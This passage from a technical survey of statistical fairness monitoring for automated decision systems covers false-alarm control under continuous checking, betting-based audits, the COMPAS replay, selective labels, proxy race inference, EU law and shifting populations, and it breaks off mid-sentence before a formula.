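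Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's simulations gave numbers of the same order. They tested a classifier that predicts high or low income on artificial people drawn from a population model, with the confidence level set at 85%. The specification required qualified women's rate of favourable predictions to be more than 0.9 times that of qualified men. The true ratio was about 0.7, and the library reported a violation after about 8,000 decisions. When they altered the classifier to favour men more, the ratio fell to about 0.6 and the library reported a violation after about 3,800. This fits the square rule, under which increasing the distance from the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 should cut the number of decisions needed to about 44% of 8,000, or roughly 3,600.

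They defend these numbers by pointing out that a large company may receive thousands of job applications a day. That is reasonable for a large company, but a small lender might take years to make 8,000 decisions. They also suggest that a developer could watch a live graph and start investigating once the average has settled, before the margins are narrow enough for a verdict. A settled average is a sensible reason to look into a program, but acting on it gives up the guarantee against false alarms.

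The third simulation checked individual fairness. The library took about 5,000 decisions to establish a violation, even though the share of similar pairs with different predictions was about nine times the limit. Two features of pair comparisons help explain the delay. First, 5,000 people form about 12.5 million pairs, but the pairs overlap, and the margin depends on the number of people, not the number of pairs. Second, the library has to divide one uncertain estimate by another, because its usual shortcut of averaging only over the relevant cases is hard to apply to pairs.

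The total computing time for pair comparisons also grows with the square of the number of decisions. At the speed Albarghouthi and Vinitsky measured, the comparisons alone would take roughly three and a half days for a run of a million decisions.

### Checking after every decision

The figure of 1,500 decisions applies to a single check, planned in advance for that point. The library, however, checks after every decision. If the developer allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm over thousands of checks can be much higher.

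One remedy is to spread the 5% over all the checks there will ever be. The *n*th check gets this share of the total failure probability δ:

$$\delta_n = \delta \cdot \frac{6}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so the shares add up to δ even if the program runs forever. Later checks get very small shares and therefore wider margins. The table shows the highest possible ratio in the worked example, with *n* counted separately in each group.

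| Decisions | One planned check | Check after every decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 7,000 | 0.69 | 0.803 |
| 8,000 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

With continuous checking, the upper bound falls below 0.8 at about 7,200 decisions, almost five times as many as with one planned check. If *n* counts all applicants together, this takes about 7,800 decisions. With the 2019 paper's looser formula and separate counts, it takes about 33,000.

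Albarghouthi and Vinitsky say they use a union bound over time but, as Henzinger and colleagues point out, do not say how they divide the failure probability δ among the checks. This choice can make the check useless for most purposes. If successive checks get δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, the shares add up to δ, but the margin on each rate never falls below about 0.59, however many people apply.

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that a monitor can give. Let *v* be the true value of the fairness measure and *I*ₜ the interval that the monitor reports after *t* observations. A monitor is pointwise sound if:

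$$\text{for every } t: \quad \Pr(v \in I_t) \geq 1 - \delta$$

It is uniformly sound if:

$$\Pr(v \in I_t \text{ for every } t) \geq 1 - \delta$$

Suppose 1,000 lenders with identical programs each run a monitor with δ = 0.05. If the monitor is pointwise sound, about 950 or more lenders have a correct interval on any given day, but the lenders with wrong intervals change over time, and eventually most may have had one. If it is uniformly sound, about 950 or more never get a wrong interval. Pointwise soundness is enough for a lender that looks at the result once, on a date fixed in advance, but an alarm that can go off at any time needs uniform soundness.

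For a fixed selection rate, which behaves like a coin with a fixed bias, Cano and colleagues give these margins for the two kinds of monitor:

$$\varepsilon_t^{\text{pointwise}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

$$\varepsilon_t^{\text{uniform}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.1\left(2\ln\!\left(\frac{\pi \ln t}{\sqrt{6}}\right) + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{t}}$$

At 95% confidence and 1,000 observations, the pointwise margin is 0.043 and the uniform margin is 0.094. At 100,000 observations, they are 0.0043 and 0.0100. The uniform guarantee makes the interval a little more than twice as wide, so reaching the same precision takes four or five times as many decisions.

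Henzinger and colleagues use a fair coin with Hoeffding margins to prove that a pointwise sound monitor can be certain to give a wrong interval eventually. The proof concerns an infinite run, and at 95% confidence the argument applies only after about 10¹⁷ tosses, so the proof alone would not worry a lender much. The repeated-testing experiments described below are better evidence of a practical problem.

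Statisticians call a series of uniformly sound intervals a confidence sequence. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) uses one to track the average score of predictions as outcomes come in.

### Two improvements from ISTA

The uniform formula comes from work by the statistician Steven Howard and colleagues on martingales. A martingale is a running total whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value. Examples include a gambler's winnings in a fair game and the running difference between the number of people a program selects and the number it would select on average.

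The union bound above counts the 5,000th and 5,001st checks as separate risks, even though they use almost the same data. Howard's method groups the checks into blocks that grow geometrically, such as 1,000 to 2,000 and then 2,000 to 4,000. A martingale inequality limits the largest error anywhere within a block, so the method only has to divide the failure probability among blocks. The number of blocks grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions, so the squared margin contains the logarithm of a logarithm where the union bound has a logarithm.

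Henzinger and colleagues describe this as an exponential improvement, which is true of how that term grows, but the practical gain is smaller because Cano and colleagues' formula also has a larger constant in front. In the worked example, their formula establishes the violation after about 6,800 decisions instead of 7,200. The advantage grows with the number of observations, and for a single rate at 95% confidence, the margin is about 19% narrower after a million. Both formulas assume that applicants are independent draws from a stable population, so processes with memory or drift need other methods.

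The second improvement is to estimate a whole expression at once. For the difference between two selection rates, the ISTA monitor pairs an applicant from group A with one from group B. It records 1 if the program selected only the first, −1 if it selected only the second, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores estimates the difference, so the monitor needs one margin with the full failure probability instead of two margins with half each.

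With equal groups and 95% confidence, this makes the interval for a single check about 8% narrower and saves about 16% of the decisions. The saving is larger for expressions with many terms. Division is an exception, as the ISTA monitor estimates the numerator and denominator separately and combines the intervals much as the 2019 library does. A developer can avoid this by writing "ratio > 0.8" as a difference:

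$$\Pr(\text{selected} \mid A) - 0.8 \cdot \Pr(\text{selected} \mid B) > 0$$

In the worked example, even this makes almost no difference, and a single check still needs about 1,500 decisions. Group B has three applicants for every two in group A, so a third of group B's applicants have no partner and their decisions go unused. Henzinger and colleagues report that their method is always at least as accurate as the 2019 one, but they compared the two on sums of probabilities for the same group of cases, where this problem does not arise.

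### Betting that the program is unfair

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach to continuous checking. A hypothetical sceptic starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the program treats two groups differently. If the program is fair, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large gain is evidence that the program is unfair.

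In the basic version, each round uses one decision from each group, written *Y*⁰ and *Y*¹, where 1 is a selection and 0 a rejection. The sceptic's wealth *K* changes as follows:

$$K_t = K_{t-1} \cdot \left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t^0 - Y_t^1)\right), \qquad K_0 = 1$$

The stake λ can be positive or negative, depending on which group the sceptic expects the program to favour, and must be set before the decisions are known. If both groups have the same selection rate, *Y*⁰ − *Y*¹ averages zero and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a result about non-negative martingales, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the test reports a violation when wealth reaches 20. Because the bound covers all rounds together, the developer can check the result after each one without further correction.

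The sceptic can test the 0.8 rule in the same way by betting on 0.8*Y*ᴮ − *Y*ᴬ, which averages zero or less if the program complies. With a stake of one quarter, the sceptic's wealth rises by 20% when the program selects the applicant from group B and rejects the one from group A, and falls by 25% when it does the reverse. It falls by 5% when the program selects both, and stays the same when it rejects both. With the selection rates in the worked example, wealth grows by about 1.3% per pair on average and reaches 20 after about 230 pairs, or roughly 600 applicants.

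That compares with about 7,000 for the interval methods, but the sceptic has the advantage of already knowing a good stake. Chugg and colleagues' method has to learn the stake from earlier decisions, using an algorithm called Online Newton Step, so it would need more applicants than the sceptic does. Still, the example shows how much of the 7,000 is due to the interval approach, which puts worst-case margins around two rates to answer one question that the bet tests directly.

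Chugg and colleagues prove that if the true gap is Δ, the expected number of rounds is at most a constant times:

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2} \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\Delta^2 \alpha}\right)$$

They also show that no test could improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The basic test eventually flags any gap, however small, which developers rarely want. A second version allows a tolerance ε. The sceptic plays two games, betting in one that the first group's rate is more than ε above the second's, and in the other that the second group's rate is more than ε above the first's. The test reports a violation if the wealth in either game reaches 2/α. Δ − ε replaces Δ in the formula, so a gap just outside the tolerance can take a very large number of decisions to establish.

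Their experiments used credit-default, census and health-insurance data, with models that violated equal opportunity. The gaps were about 0.03 for credit and 0.06 for insurance. They give 1.1 for the census data, which must be a misprint, since the models' outputs lie between 0 and 1. They compared betting with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. A permutation test is designed for a single use, so they repeated it each time a new batch arrived.

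Without a correction for repeated testing, the permutation test sometimes found violations sooner than betting, but only at settings where it also flagged fair models around half the time. Halving the allowed error with each batch fixed this for stable data but slowed detection. Betting kept false alarms below the chosen limit and was almost always the fastest method for a given false-alarm rate. After Chugg and colleagues reweighted the cases, it also worked on data that over-represented some regions of the country, though detection took longer. For a developer who mainly wants an alarm for selection rates, betting looks like the best available choice, and the code is public.

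A betting test of this kind can't show that a program complies, because low wealth may only mean that there is too little evidence. An interval method can, if the whole interval lies on the compliant side of the limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes another test that can find either compliance or a violation. After each query to a model, it compares how well the data fit two pairs of selection rates: the best-fitting pair that differ by more than the tolerance, and the best-fitting pair that don't. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and a model has selected 50 of 100 people in one group and 70 of 100 in the other. The best-fitting violating rates make this result about 2.9 times as likely as the best-fitting compliant rates do. The test reports a violation if this ratio becomes high enough, and compliance if it becomes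 low enough.

In experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, tests of models close to the tolerance often ran out of queries before reaching a conclusion. Equal opportunity needed more data than demographic parity, partly because only people with a positive true outcome count. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions could make checks of demographic parity much faster, but did not reliably help with equal opportunity near the tolerance. The researchers state that their stopping limits are working thresholds without an exact guarantee, so their test is a weaker basis for an alarm than betting. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on the betting literature. "Anytime-valid" guarantees hold whenever the tester decides to stop.

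### RTLola's smoothing

To limit early fluctuations, an RTLola monitor can add imaginary cases to the real ones, as Baumeister and colleagues did in the COMPAS check. The developer chooses a starting assumption γ about a rate and a weight κ, the number of imaginary cases behind it. The monitor then estimates the rate as:

$$\frac{\text{selected} + \gamma\kappa}{\text{applicants} + \kappa}$$

With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, a company that rejects its first female applicant gets an estimated selection rate for women of 12/25, or 48%, instead of 0%. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate. This is a standard method from Bayesian statistics, but it sets no limit on the probability of a false alarm. (FairMon's `confidence` option sets κ, so it is a number of cases and has nothing to do with a confidence level.)

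Baumeister and colleagues tested these settings on a simulated company, with the monitor's alarm threshold set to 0.1. In the unfair version, the company accepted each man with probability 0.5 and each woman with probability 0.2, and the monitor raised alarms constantly from about time step 85. In the fair version, both probabilities were 0.5 and the monitor raised no alarms. They conclude that monitoring can tell fair from unfair systems after a reasonably small number of decisions.

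The quiet run is weaker evidence than it appears. Once 24 women and 24 men have applied to the fair company, the smoothed gap exceeds 0.1 if the numbers accepted differ by five or more. The probability of that is about 19% at that point in the run alone. Detection is fast, but the risk of false alarms is far above the 5% limit in the worked example.

In a second experiment, meant to help developers choose the settings, Baumeister and colleagues simulated four ways of assigning university students to seminars: by order of application, at random, by qualification, and by a method designed to equalize men's and women's acceptance rates in the long run. For each method they generated 2,000 scenarios with 100 applicants and counted the alarms for demographic parity. With a threshold of 0.1 and a weight of 30, random assignment caused about 6 times as many alarms as the equalizing method. With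 a weight of 80, it caused 187 times as many. At a weight of 54 and a threshold of 0.085, even the equalizing method set off 1,031 alarms over 200,000 events.

They recommend choosing settings that give the desired contrast between methods. But random assignment gives men and women the same chance of a place, so every alarm about it is false by the 2019 library's standard. The contrast of 187 to 1 is useful if the university wants men and women to receive places in proportion to their applications in each round. If it wants to know whether its procedure favours one sex, these settings would mostly alert it to differences that arose by chance.

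## Missing group data and outcomes that arrive late

The calculations in the previous section assume that the monitor has every fact the fairness definition refers to. Often it has only the decision. What else it needs depends on the definition:

| Definition | Needed besides the decision | When a lender could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Group | At the decision |
| Conditional statistical parity | Group and the legitimate factor | At the decision |
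| Equal opportunity | Group, and which applicants would repay | Months or years later |
| Equalized odds | Group, and whether each applicant would repay or default | Months or years later |
| Individual fairness | The fields that define similarity | At the decision |

Only individual fairness can be checked without knowing each person's group, and many firms have never recorded group membership. Outcomes arrive late, and for some people they never arrive.

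### Two years of waiting in Broward County

A well-known example of late outcomes comes from Broward County, Florida, where judges use COMPAS scores when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 11,757 people assessed before trial. It then collected court records up to April 2016 and counted anyone arrested for a new crime within two years as a reoffender. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

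Baumeister and colleagues replayed these records in date order through an RTLola monitor to simulate live events. Only the screening event carries a defendant's ethnic group and score, so when a reoffending event arrives, the monitor looks them up by identification number. It treats all events with the same number as one trial, and different defendants' trials as independent.

COMPAS predicts offences over two years. Suppose it rates one defendant low-risk and another high-risk on 2 January 2013. If the low-risk defendant reoffends on 3 January, the mistake is already clear. If the high-risk defendant does not reoffend, nobody can call the score a false positive until January 2015.

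Once those two years had passed, the monitor raised an alarm in less than a month. ProPublica's figures make that speed plausible. With false positive rates of 45% and 23%, and the 100 imaginary cases per group described earlier, the smoothed gap would pass the threshold of 0.1 after about 110 Black and 90 white defendants had gone two years without reoffending, which is roughly a month's worth of cases. (The rates in the replay differ somewhat. Baumeister and colleagues count scores above 6 as high risk and attribute that cut-off to ProPublica, which actually used 5 and above.)

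The alarm would have come about 15 months before ProPublica finished collecting its data, but after the county had scored every defendant in the data set, since the last screenings were in December 2014. Baumeister and colleagues argue that the initial two years matter little because such tools stay in use for a long time. That is reasonable for a score that a county uses unchanged for a decade, but a developer who replaces the model every year would only get results for versions already out of use.

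Counting reoffenders as soon as they reoffend shortens the wait for outcomes, but it can inflate the measured reoffending rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes this error in ProPublica's two-year file, which kept people if ProPublica had followed them for two years or if they had already reoffended. The file therefore included 998 reoffenders screened too late for a full two-year follow-up, but no non-reoffenders from the same months. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The false positive rate did not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

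A live monitor that counted reoffenders immediately and everyone else after two years would have a worse version of this problem. For the first two years, it would report a reoffending rate of 100%. The true positive rate would be less distorted because it uses only reoffenders, but early on it would cover only those who reoffended quickly. The specification's 730-day wait avoids both problems.

### Stored records and a live feed

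The replay shows that a monitor can apply a two-year rule to real records and detect a large gap soon after the first outcomes are final, but live monitoring would be harder.

The journalists matched scores to court records afterward, by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400. A live monitor would have to receive each new arrest record promptly and with the right identification number. If a record went missing, the monitor would count a reoffender with a high score as a false positive.

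The monitor also doesn't account for time in jail. Its 730 days run from the screening and its inputs include nothing about detention, whereas ProPublica excluded jail time when deciding whether it had followed someone for two years. A defendant who spends 18 of the 24 months in jail has only six months in which to reoffend. Judges use the score to decide whom to detain, so a high score can lead to a detention that prevents the predicted offence. The monitor would then record a false positive.

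The recorded outcome is also an arrest rather than a crime, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the monitor's "true" outcomes include that bias. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who raised this possibility about a similar risk score.

Finally, Baumeister and colleagues already knew from ProPublica's investigation that the error rates differed. One correct alarm on a known case does not show how often the same settings would flag a fair score.

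### Borrowers the lender refused

Refused applicants' outcomes never arrive, because the decision determines whose outcomes anyone can record. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem.

Checking equal opportunity using only the people whose outcomes are known can hide a gap between groups. The invented lender from the first section approved 160 of the 200 women who would repay, but it has repayment records for only those 160. Its approval rate among women known to be good borrowers is therefore 160 of 160, or 100%. The rate for men is also 100%, at 384 of 384. The measured gap is zero, and it would still be zero if the lender had approved only ten of those 200 women.

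Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that an equal-opportunity gap computed only on accepted people is always zero. The gap in false positive rates is also always zero, because the lender approved every known defaulter. Any lender would therefore pass a full equalized-odds check on these records. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use outcomes.

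Lenders have an older technique called reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. The result then depends on the estimates:

| Treatment of refused applicants | Women's true positive rate | Men's true positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use their real outcomes (impossible in practice) | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Leave them out | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Assume they would repay as often as approved applicants of the same sex | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

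In the last row, the lender assumes that refused women would have repaid at the same 80% rate as approved women, which means 160 of the 200 refused women would have repaid. The estimated rate is then 160 / 320, or 50%. The figures of 50% and 70% are the lender's approval rates. Under this assumption, the check for equal opportunity tests demographic parity instead, so a lender that satisfies equal opportunity appears to violate it.

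Valdrighi and colleagues derive a formula for the distortion. Let *r* be the share of a group that the lender refuses, *e* the amount by which the estimates overstate repayment among the refused, and *q* the share of the whole group that would repay according to the completed data:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{r\,e}{q}\right)$$

For the women, *r* is 0.5. The lender assumed that 80% of those refused would repay when only 20% would, so *e* is 0.6, and *q* is 0.8. The measured rate is 0.8 × (1 − 0.3 / 0.8), or 0.5.

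Estimates that are too low hide real gaps. Suppose the lender had approved only 100 of the 200 women who would repay. If its model predicted that just 25 of the refused women would have repaid, the measured rate would be 100 / 125, or 80%, and the lender would pass. This could happen in practice, because a lender that underrates women when it decides on loans may also underrate them when it fills in the missing outcomes.

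A lender can get direct evidence about refused applicants only by lending to some people like them. Suppose it lends to 20 of the 200 refused women, chosen at random, and four repay. It can then estimate that 40 of the 200 would have repaid, which gives the correct true positive rate of 80%. But the other 16 default, which harms them as well as the lender. The estimate is also rough. If two or six had repaid, which could easily happen by chance, the measured rate would be 89% or 73%.

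Valdrighi and colleagues use a more efficient version of this idea. Their algorithm gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones, and makes the lender more likely to keep accepting some applicants it is unsure about. On partly simulated populations, it came close to the fairness and returns of a system that had everyone's true outcomes. But it works by changing the lending policy, which a monitor cannot do.

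Selection can also begin before anyone applies. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) discusses whether a fairness measure for hiring should describe one company's applicants or everyone who applies for similar jobs, and notes that people may choose where to apply based on their chances of success. A monitor has records only of the company's own applicants, so if women have stopped applying because the company rarely hires them, its selection rates will not show that they stopped.

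### Guessing someone's ethnicity from a name and address

American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but, except for mortgages, generally also bars them from asking about race (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Regulators have therefore inferred race from other data, notably in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013.

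The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname *s* with the area *g* where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to a racial group *r*:

$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to 0.3% of all Black residents and 0.1% of all white residents. The estimated probability that someone with that surname in that area is Black is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. This calculation assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group, which fails when relatives with the same name live near each other.

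Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. Their data covered about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. The accuracies they report, 86.1% for white and 73.9% for Black, are the shares of people *labelled* white or Black who had described themselves that way. Of the voters who described themselves as Black, the method labelled 65% as Black and 32% as white.

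Errors of this size can change the result of a fairness check. Suppose a lender approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.71. Its applicants have the same racial mix as the Black and white voters in North Carolina, and the labelling errors are unrelated to its decisions. The group labelled Black would include many white applicants, which would raise its approval rate to about 54.5%. The approval rate for the group labelled white would be 67.8%. The measured ratio would then be 0.804, so the lender would pass the 0.8 rule despite violating it. Collecting more decisions would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong ratio.

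In practice, errors in inferred group membership are often related to the decisions, and then the measured gap can also be too large. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for their postal area, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by stated race and $3.42 higher by inferred race, a gap almost 30% larger. If the misclassifications had been random, the measured gap would have shrunk to about $1.71. It grew instead because the inference and the premiums both depend partly on location. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the inferred gaps were slightly smaller than the real ones.

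The premiums in this study varied only by area, age and sex, so location probably mattered more than it would for a typical loan. Even so, a developer who uses inferred race cannot assume that the error is on the safe side. A firm that can obtain stated race for even a sample of its applicants can measure the error and report how much it might change the result.

Asking people directly can also give misleading results, because some decline to answer. If a lender surveyed 200 approved and 200 refused women after its decisions, and 80% of the approved women but only 40% of the refused women replied, the women's selection rate would appear to be 67% (160 of 240) instead of 50%. Asking before the decision at least prevents the decision from influencing who answers.

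*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tests whether hiding some or all of the group labels in American census data from five training methods changes which method an audit would recommend. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. This may be reassuring about labels missing from training, but the audit still used all the labels to measure fairness, so the experiment does not cover a monitor that lacks the labels it needs for that measurement.

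### Totals without individual records

A firm can sometimes compute selection rates without learning anyone's group. In secure multi-party computation, several organisations calculate a result from data that none of them can read alone. For example, each job applicant could write 1 for "woman" or 0 for "man" and split it into two numbers that add up to it, such as 734 and −733 for a 1. The employer gets one number and an outside body gets the other. Each organisation adds up its numbers for all applicants, and then separately for those hired. Combining the two organisations' sums gives the number of women who applied and the number of women hired, but neither organisation learns which applicants were women. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes protocols of this kind for monitoring hiring software.

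Checking after every decision undermines this protection. If the total number of women rises from 400 to 401 when one person applies, anyone watching the total learns that person's sex. The organisations could release totals only in batches, or add random noise to them. If the noise typically shifts each count by about 10, "200 of 400 women approved" could appear as 210 of 390 or 190 of 410, a rate of 54% or 46% instead of 50%, so the monitor needs a wider margin of error. RTLola already has privacy mechanisms, and Baumeister and colleagues plan to integrate them into FairMon.

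### What the EU now permits

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories. Consent is one of the exceptions, but employers can rarely rely on it in hiring. *Co-designing for Compliance* cites the European Data Protection Board's view that people are unlikely to consent freely when the organisation has much more power than they do.

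The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias detection only for providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or put them on the market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened the exception. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its new Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, the organisations that use them, and providers and deployers of other AI systems.

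They may process special categories of personal data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must pseudonymise the data, control access to it, keep it from other parties and record why they needed it. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

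A monitor for demographic parity fits these conditions fairly well. Synthetic applicants cannot show whom a lender really approves, and the monitor can discard each person's ethnicity after updating a total. A check like the COMPAS one fits less well, because it has to keep each person's group for two years. The rule against access by other parties appears to prevent a lender from sending ethnicity data to an outside monitoring company. It is less clear whether the rule also forbids secure computation, which splits the data into halves that are meaningless on their own.

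The article also treats sellers and users of software differently. For providers of high-risk systems, the permission is still tied to the Act's rules on training, validation and test data. A bank that uses a purchased credit score therefore seems to have a clearer legal basis for monitoring live decisions than the company that sold it. *Co-designing for Compliance*, which predates the amendment, concluded that monitoring a live system's outputs had to rely on the GDPR alone.

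Article 4a permits bias checks for deployers and for other AI systems, but does not require them. The Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027.

### Moderation decisions on Google Play

Public data can let outsiders monitor a company without its cooperation, but the data may lack the facts needed to check a fairness definition. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, large online platforms must give reasons when they restrict content, and these reasons go into a public database. Baumeister and colleagues connected FairMon to this database and examined Google Play's decisions in December 2025. For each language, the monitor tracked the daily share of moderation decisions that were automated.

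The share stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English content. For German content it varied widely, often falling below 80%, but rose to nearly 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators, so moderation in those languages would rely too much on automated decisions. They suggest that moderation quality may therefore depend on the language and the day of the week.

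The staffing explanation is plausible, especially for the weekends. Suppose software handles 400 German items every day, while moderators handle 100 on a weekday and 5 on a Sunday. The automated share would rise from 80% on a weekday to 99% on Sunday, even though the software treated German content the same way all week.

But an automation rate is neither a selection rate nor an error rate, so these figures do not show that any language group was treated unfairly. Suppose software wrongly restricts content in 5% of its decisions and people do so in 2% of theirs. With 95% automation, Italian content would have an error rate of 4.85%, and German content, with 80%, would have 4.4%. If the software's error rate on German content were 8% instead, the overall German rate would be 6.8%, so the same automation rates are compatible with either language being worse off.

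The study has no error rates by language. It also can't give the share of German or Italian items that Google restricted, because a database of restrictions omits the content that moderators left alone. Readers can't check how the monitor computed the automation rates, because the appendix prints the COMPAS specification under the heading for the language specification. Having fluent reviewers re-examine a sample of decisions in each language would be a better test of whether the weekend pattern harms anyone.

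## Checking models that are retrained and populations that change

Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's statistics rely on two assumptions that live systems often break. Applicants must arrive independently from one fixed population, and the decision procedure must be a pure function, so that the same record always gets the same decision.

Suppose a lender's model has decided on 10,000 women and 10,000 men and approved 60% of each. After retraining, it approves 36% of women and still 60% of men. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's has dropped from 1 to 0.6, but a check that keeps adding to the old totals will measure little change at first. After 1,000 more women have applied, their running approval rate is still 57.8%. The measured ratio falls to 0.8 only once 10,000 women have applied since the retraining, and by then the new model has refused about 2,400 more women than the old one would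 have.

If the decision procedure is a language model, the developer can cause a similar jump without retraining, by changing the prompt (the instructions given to the model). Adding "prefer applicants with unbroken employment" would probably lower the approval rate of people who have taken parental leave.

In a feedback loop, past decisions change the people or data that come later. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants, which work better for native speakers. If dissatisfied non-native speakers stop using the product, the company collects less of their speech, and the next version may work even worse for them.

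### Past decisions, past probabilities and the current probability

Once a system can change, "the lender's approval rate for women" becomes ambiguous. Cano and colleagues model each group's decisions as tosses of a coin whose bias may change between tosses. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the lender approved the *i*th woman and 0 if it refused her, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability of approval that women faced at that moment. After *t* women, there are three different quantities to monitor:

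$$\text{outcome fairness} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} x_i \qquad \text{bias fairness} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} p_i \qquad \text{current fairness} = p_t$$

Outcome fairness is the share of women the lender has approved so far. Bias fairness is the average of the approval probabilities at the time of those decisions, and current fairness is the approval probability now. To compare two groups, a monitor computes the same quantity for each and takes the difference.

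These quantities can differ widely. A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications a month from each sex and alternates between two models. In odd months it approves 70% of women and 50% of men, and in even months it does the reverse. After a year, the gap in bias fairness is exactly zero, and the gap in outcome fairness is probably within about 0.01 of zero. But the gap in current fairness was 0.2 every month, so every applicant faced a model that favored one sex, and an annual report of approval rates would not reveal this.

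Checking outcome fairness needs no statistics, because the monitor has recorded every decision. Bias fairness is almost as easy to check, because Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to sequences in which each value may depend on earlier ones. It gives the same margin for the average of the past probabilities, however often the lender retrains. A full-history interval around 57.8% would therefore still be correct for the average over both versions of the retrained model, but badly wrong for the version now in use.

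Current fairness is much harder to monitor. If the probability of approval can change after every decision, a single approval or refusal is the only direct evidence of its current value.

### Why the long-run value needs an assumption

A monitor can also try to determine the value one of these quantities will have after some number of further decisions. The long-run value is the limit as that number approaches infinity, and Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can establish it for every possible system.

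They compare a coin that always lands tails with one that lands tails for the first *k* tosses and heads ever after. Up to toss *k*, the two records are identical, but the long-run share of heads is 0 for the first coin and 1 for the second. Since *k* can be any number, no run of tails is long enough to show which coin produced it. Similarly, a lender that has refused its first million female applicants might approve every woman from tomorrow. The only interval that contains the long-run share in both cases runs from 0 to 1, which is useless because it includes every possible value.

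Sometimes an approval rate has no long-run value. Henzinger and colleagues (2025) describe a sequence of alternating blocks of 0s and 1s in which each block is twice as long as the one before. A lender following this sequence would refuse one woman, approve two, refuse four, approve eight and so on. The approval rate for women would keep swinging between about one third and two thirds.

A monitor that predicts anything therefore has to rule out some kinds of change in advance. The ISTA monitors do so in different ways:

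| System | What the monitor has to assume or know | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One unchanging probability | That the probability never changes | Past, current and long-run values |
| Visible Markov chain | Which state the system is in at each step | Transition probabilities and values a set number of steps ahead |
| Hidden Markov chain | That the chain has settled, and a limit on its mixing time | Long-run values |
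| Population that shifts with decisions | How much each event shifts the population's average | The current value |

### Systems with memory

In the visible Markov chain, applicants need not arrive independently. For example, a refusal may make the next applicant more likely to be a man. Each time a woman applies, the monitor records 1 if she is approved and 0 if she is refused. The chance of moving from "woman applies" to "approved" is the same every time, so these 1s and 0s behave like tosses of one coin, and the usual margins apply even though the order of applicants has a pattern.

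This method would fail for the alternating lender if the states left out the model version, because the chance of approval would change every month. If the lender logs the version with each decision, the states can include it, and the monitor can estimate a separate rate for each model. It would find a gap of 0.2 for each version, in opposite directions. Recording the version is probably the easiest remedy for retraining.

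Without that record, the chain's state is hidden from the monitor. Cano and colleagues illustrate this with a system that rarely switches between two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The long-run share of heads is one half. If the chance of switching after each toss is one in 10,000, the system has about a 90% chance of never having switched after 1,000 tosses. If its first coin was the one that favors heads, a monitor that assumes a fixed bias would then report something like 0.90 ± 0.04 with 95% confidence.

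The hidden-chain monitor avoids this mistake by widening its interval according to the mixing time, τ, which is roughly how long the starting point continues to matter. For a long run of *t* observations, the pointwise margin for a quantity computed from *n* consecutive observations is approximately:

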